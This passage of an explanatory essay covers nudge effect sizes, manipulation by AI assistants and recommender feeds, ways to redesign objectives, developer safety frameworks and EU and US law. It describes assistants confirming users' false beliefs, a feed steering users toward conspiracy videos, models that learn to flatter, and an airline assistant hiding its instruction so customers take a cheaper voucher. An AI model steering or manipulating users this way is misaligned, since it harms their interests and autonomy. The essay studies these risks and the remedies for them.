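An effect of 0.04 would raise the share choosing salad from 50% to about 52%. The paper's title slightly overstates this result, because the data fitted a small average effect about as well as no effect. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.11, and the data favoured a real effect by about three to one.

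Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. Mertens and colleagues published a reply. Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, calls it remarkably conciliatory and says it disputes none of the substantive objections.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining every trial that two large American nudge units had run. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, the 126 trials covered 23 million people, and the nudges increased take-up of the encouraged behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges reported in academic journals. The 1.4-point figure is probably the best single estimate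 of what an ordinary nudge achieves when a government uses it.

### Why a small average is weak protection

A rise of 1.4 percentage points in a yes-or-no choice means that, on balance, 14 people in every 1,000 chose differently. The average change is small because few people changed their choice, but each of them changed it completely.

The effects of nudges also vary widely. Szaszi and colleagues report that, if publication bias is severe, 95% of effects would lie within 1.00 of an average of 0.08. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a fifth of nudges would have an effect above 0.5, and more than two fifths would backfire. The true variation may be smaller, since differences in publication bias could account for some of the estimated variation.

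Even defaults, which are among the most reliable nudges, vary a great deal in their effects. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which the effect of one default ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9 across groups of participants. In another study, attendance at colonoscopies was 22% lower when patients received an appointment by post than when they had to make their own. The review concludes that nobody can yet reliably predict which nudges will work where.

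This should discourage a government department that must choose one letter to send to everybody. But a platform that can run randomised tests doesn't need to predict which nudges will work, because it can try fifty and keep the best few, so the average nudge is a poor guide to what such a platform could do. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect of 1.16 for RaCaS, the schedule that adjusted its rewards to each player in the two-button game. Players had no prior reason to prefer either button, so we shouldn't expect the same figure in a shop, but the result shows that people who barely respond to a reminder can respond strongly to a system that adjusts to them.

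### Noticing, warnings and second opinions

People resist manipulation more when it is crude. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz on dark patterns, which are website designs that confuse or pressure users. Mild versions more than doubled the share of people who signed up for a dubious service, while aggressive versions provoked anger and distrust. A company that tests its designs and tracks complaints will therefore tend to choose the mild ones.

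In interviews, Shi and colleagues found that people most often missed subtle manipulation by chatbots when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. Some participants recognised a manipulative reply and still preferred it because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. The sample was too small to show how common these reasons are.

Warnings offer limited protection. In the e-book experiment described earlier, a warning and "Sponsored" labels only slightly reduced the share of people who picked a sponsored book. Isabel Gallegos and co-authors reported in 2025 that labelling policy messages as written by AI did not make them less persuasive, although most readers believed the label. Neither warning included advice on how to respond. A notice reading "this voucher is worth $270 less than your refund" would give the airline's customer information they could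 act on.

A second opinion can do more, at least in politics. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault showed in 2004 that one side's wording of an issue swayed people who heard only that side, but people who heard both sides mostly chose the position that suited their existing values. An airline's customer could get a second opinion by pasting the offer into another company's assistant. This helps only if the second assistant has no similar goal and the customer thinks to ask it.

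Many effects also weaken over time, including those of the political conversations described earlier. *Choice architecture interventions to change physical activity and sedentary behavior*, a review of nudges such as signs encouraging people to take the stairs, found that the nudges seemed to work less well once they were removed. But a feed or an assistant that people use every day could keep nudging them.

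### Deference in real conversations

People in experiments know they are being studied. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead examined 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, they used Claude models to rate the conversations and summarise groups of them.

They looked for what they call disempowerment, where a user comes away with false beliefs, or makes judgements or takes actions that don't fit their own values. A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so they mainly counted conversations in which this could happen. They also counted signs that it had happened, such as a user regretting a message the assistant had written.

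| Risk to the user | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Leaving personal decisions or actions to the assistant | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |
| Leaving moral judgements to the assistant | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |

These rates are low, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. The risk also varied by subject, with moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those on software.

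The assistant usually confirmed falsehoods that users had suggested, such as a suspicion that relatives and officials were conspiring against them, and seldom invented its own. Other users asked for the exact words to send to a partner and sent them unchanged. Some later wrote that "it wasn't me", but users rarely pushed back.

The study did not check whether the assistant was trying to bring about a particular outcome, so its findings are not evidence of steering. They do show that some people accept an assistant's verdicts almost without question, and an operator with a goal could take advantage of them. Second opinions may not protect these people, because in about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence on the assistant, the user had no other support or had rejected it.

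The figures are rough. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, so they missed anyone who followed bad advice and never came back to mention it. The true rate of harm is therefore probably higher than the table shows, and the rates for other companies' assistants may be quite different.

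### Objectives that stop rewarding influence

If users can't reliably resist steering, developers could try to remove the incentive to steer them. The table compares ways of changing the score in the two-item feed from the previous section.

| Scoring rule | News | Conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score over ten steps | 10.0 | 13.7 |
| Only the first two steps count | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| No credit for gains made by changing the user's taste | 10.0 | 2.0 |
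| Five points off for changing the user's taste | 10.0 | 8.7 |

Each of the three changes makes news the better choice, and each has a cost.

Shortening the horizon (the second row) is the easiest option to build. As the clickbait example showed, it doesn't stop influence that is rewarded immediately. It also discourages a system from accepting a lower score now for the user's later benefit. Suppose a language app gets 1 point a day for easy exercises, while hard ones get it 0.5 on the first day and 1.5 a day afterwards, as the learner improves. An app that counts only one day will always choose the easy exercises. An app that counts three days will choose the hard ones, because they total 3.5 points and the easy ones total 3.

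Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed the third rule in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). An action can raise the score directly, because the user likes the video, or indirectly, by changing what the user likes. Their method counts the direct path and ignores the indirect one. An ordinary system maximises the first of these expressions, and theirs maximises the second:

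E[Σ R(*a*ₜ, θₜ under π)]  and  E[Σ R(*a*ₜ, θₜ under π₀)]

The feed scores every video by the taste the user would have had if left alone. A conspiracy video therefore earns 0.2 points no matter how many the user has already watched, so showing one at each of ten steps earns 2.0.

The developer has to estimate what users' tastes would be without the feed's influence, which nobody can observe once the feed has been running. Estimating treatment effects on purchases poses the same problem. The rule also removes the reward for changing users but doesn't forbid changing them. If the videos that users already like happen to make them angrier, the feed will keep showing those videos.

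A penalty does discourage the change in users' preferences itself. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues suggested in 2022 that developers predict how a recommender would shift users' preferences and penalise shifts that differ from those under a policy they trust. The size of the penalty is hard to set. A five-point penalty is enough to keep conspiracy videos out of the feed over ten steps, but over twenty steps those videos lead by 8.7 points, so the feed would still show them. A very large penalty would stop the feed from showing anything that might interest a user in a new subject.

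Developers could also train on judgements that people make after reflection, for example by asking a traveller a month later whether the voucher was a good choice. Such answers are slow to collect, and many people won't reply. Sharma and colleagues' data suggest that reflection could correct for actions users come to regret, but would miss false beliefs they still hold. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their own values, probably because many of these users had expressed regret. But it stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs.

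A preference model, which developers train on judgements of replies and then use to score new ones, may not solve the problem either. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts to invite disempowering answers and generated 32 replies to each. The share of disempowering replies stayed about the same when they chose the replies that Anthropic's preference model scored highest, even though Anthropic had trained that model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

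### When changing someone is the point

Good advice also changes people, which is a problem for all these remedies. A doctor who persuades a patient to stop smoking, for example, has changed what the patient wants. If a developer included enjoyment in the state that a tutoring system should leave alone, the path-specific rule would give the system no credit for a lesson that made later lessons more enjoyable.

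Developers therefore have to decide which changes in a user a system may earn credit for, and there is no formula for deciding. Giving credit for changes in knowledge but not in tastes would suit a tutor, but not a system asked to help someone learn to like vegetables. Letting users choose the change in advance seems the most promising approach. A person who says "get me into opera" has authorised a change of taste. The user of the video feed never asked to become interested in conspiracies. But some of the best advice is about changes that people haven't thought of and so can't authorise in advance.

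### What developers test for

These objectives remain research proposals. Developers' published safety frameworks mostly concern what a model can do. Google DeepMind, for example, announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In its current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

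Google DeepMind tests models against its thresholds before their first outside release, and sets lower alert levels to give early warning. If a model reached the manipulation threshold, the company would need a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk was acceptable, before releasing it to the public. It recommends fairly modest protection against theft of such a model, reasoning that manipulation causes harm slowly and that society can defend itself.

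*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports the tests behind this threshold. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) says Google DeepMind has released the materials so that others can repeat the experiments, and plans to study audio, video and AI agents. She also cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

The threshold leaves out most of the steering discussed so far. The framework gives no number for "substantially" or "severe", and it calls the threshold exploratory. It also classes manipulation as misuse, which means somebody using the model to cause harm. An airline that moves a million customers towards vouchers would probably cause much less than severe harm, and if a model had learned to flatter its users, nobody would be misusing it. When weighing the risk of a release, the company may also consider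 whether rivals already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, so one careless competitor could lead the others to lower their standards.

Other developers have been more hesitant. In its first framework, in 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the list and left it to other measures, such as rules against using its products for political campaigning. Anthropic wrote in its October 2024 policy that it did not yet understand persuasion well enough to make commitments about it. Both companies revise these documents often. Even with a threshold for catastrophic persuasion, a customer would not know whether an assistant was working for the airline.

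### What the law forbids

The European Union has banned some manipulation by AI since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

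The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in the same month. They aren't binding, but they partly clarify the word "purposefully". Distorting behaviour can be either the objective or the effect of the technique, and a system may be covered if it learned to manipulate in training, even if nobody intended it to. The therapy assistant trained on thumbs-up ratings could therefore fall under the ban. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion that is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy. They include financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury. Whether harm is significant depends on factors such as how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it is reversible.

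The next table applies the article to the airline's voucher.

| Requirement | Does the voucher case meet it? |
|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably. The assistant hides the airline's instruction and presents the customer's shortage of money as a reason to take the smaller amount. |
| Material distortion | Perhaps. The customer knows both amounts, so a regulator would have to show that the advice impaired the decision and changed it. |
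| Significant harm | Doubtful for one customer who loses $270, but easier to argue if the airline does this to thousands of people who are short of money. |

The case would most likely fail the requirement of significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) fits the case more closely in one respect, because it bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, but it also requires significant harm. The reply that told a customer with a head injury to sleep it off would be a much stronger case under either ban.

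National authorities have been able to impose these fines since August 2025. No published decision appears to have applied the ban to a chat assistant yet, so the courts still have to settle what "significant" means.

It is easier to apply consumer law to the voucher. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It does not require significant harm. The airline could reply that anybody using its website knows it wants to save money. A regulator could answer that the assistant presented a sales pitch as advice about what was best for the customer.

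If the airline itself had cancelled a flight covered by EU air passenger rights rules, it would have to pay the refund within seven days and could give a voucher instead only with the passenger's signed agreement. That requirement protects customers who do nothing, since they get cash, but gives less protection to a customer whom the assistant has talked into signing.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices of any kind. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the commission's claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made it hard to cancel. Investigators could inspect the web pages involved in that case. To build a similar case over a chat assistant, they would need the system prompt, to see what the assistant was instructed to do, and ideally the company's own randomised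 tests, to see how many customers' choices the instruction had changed.
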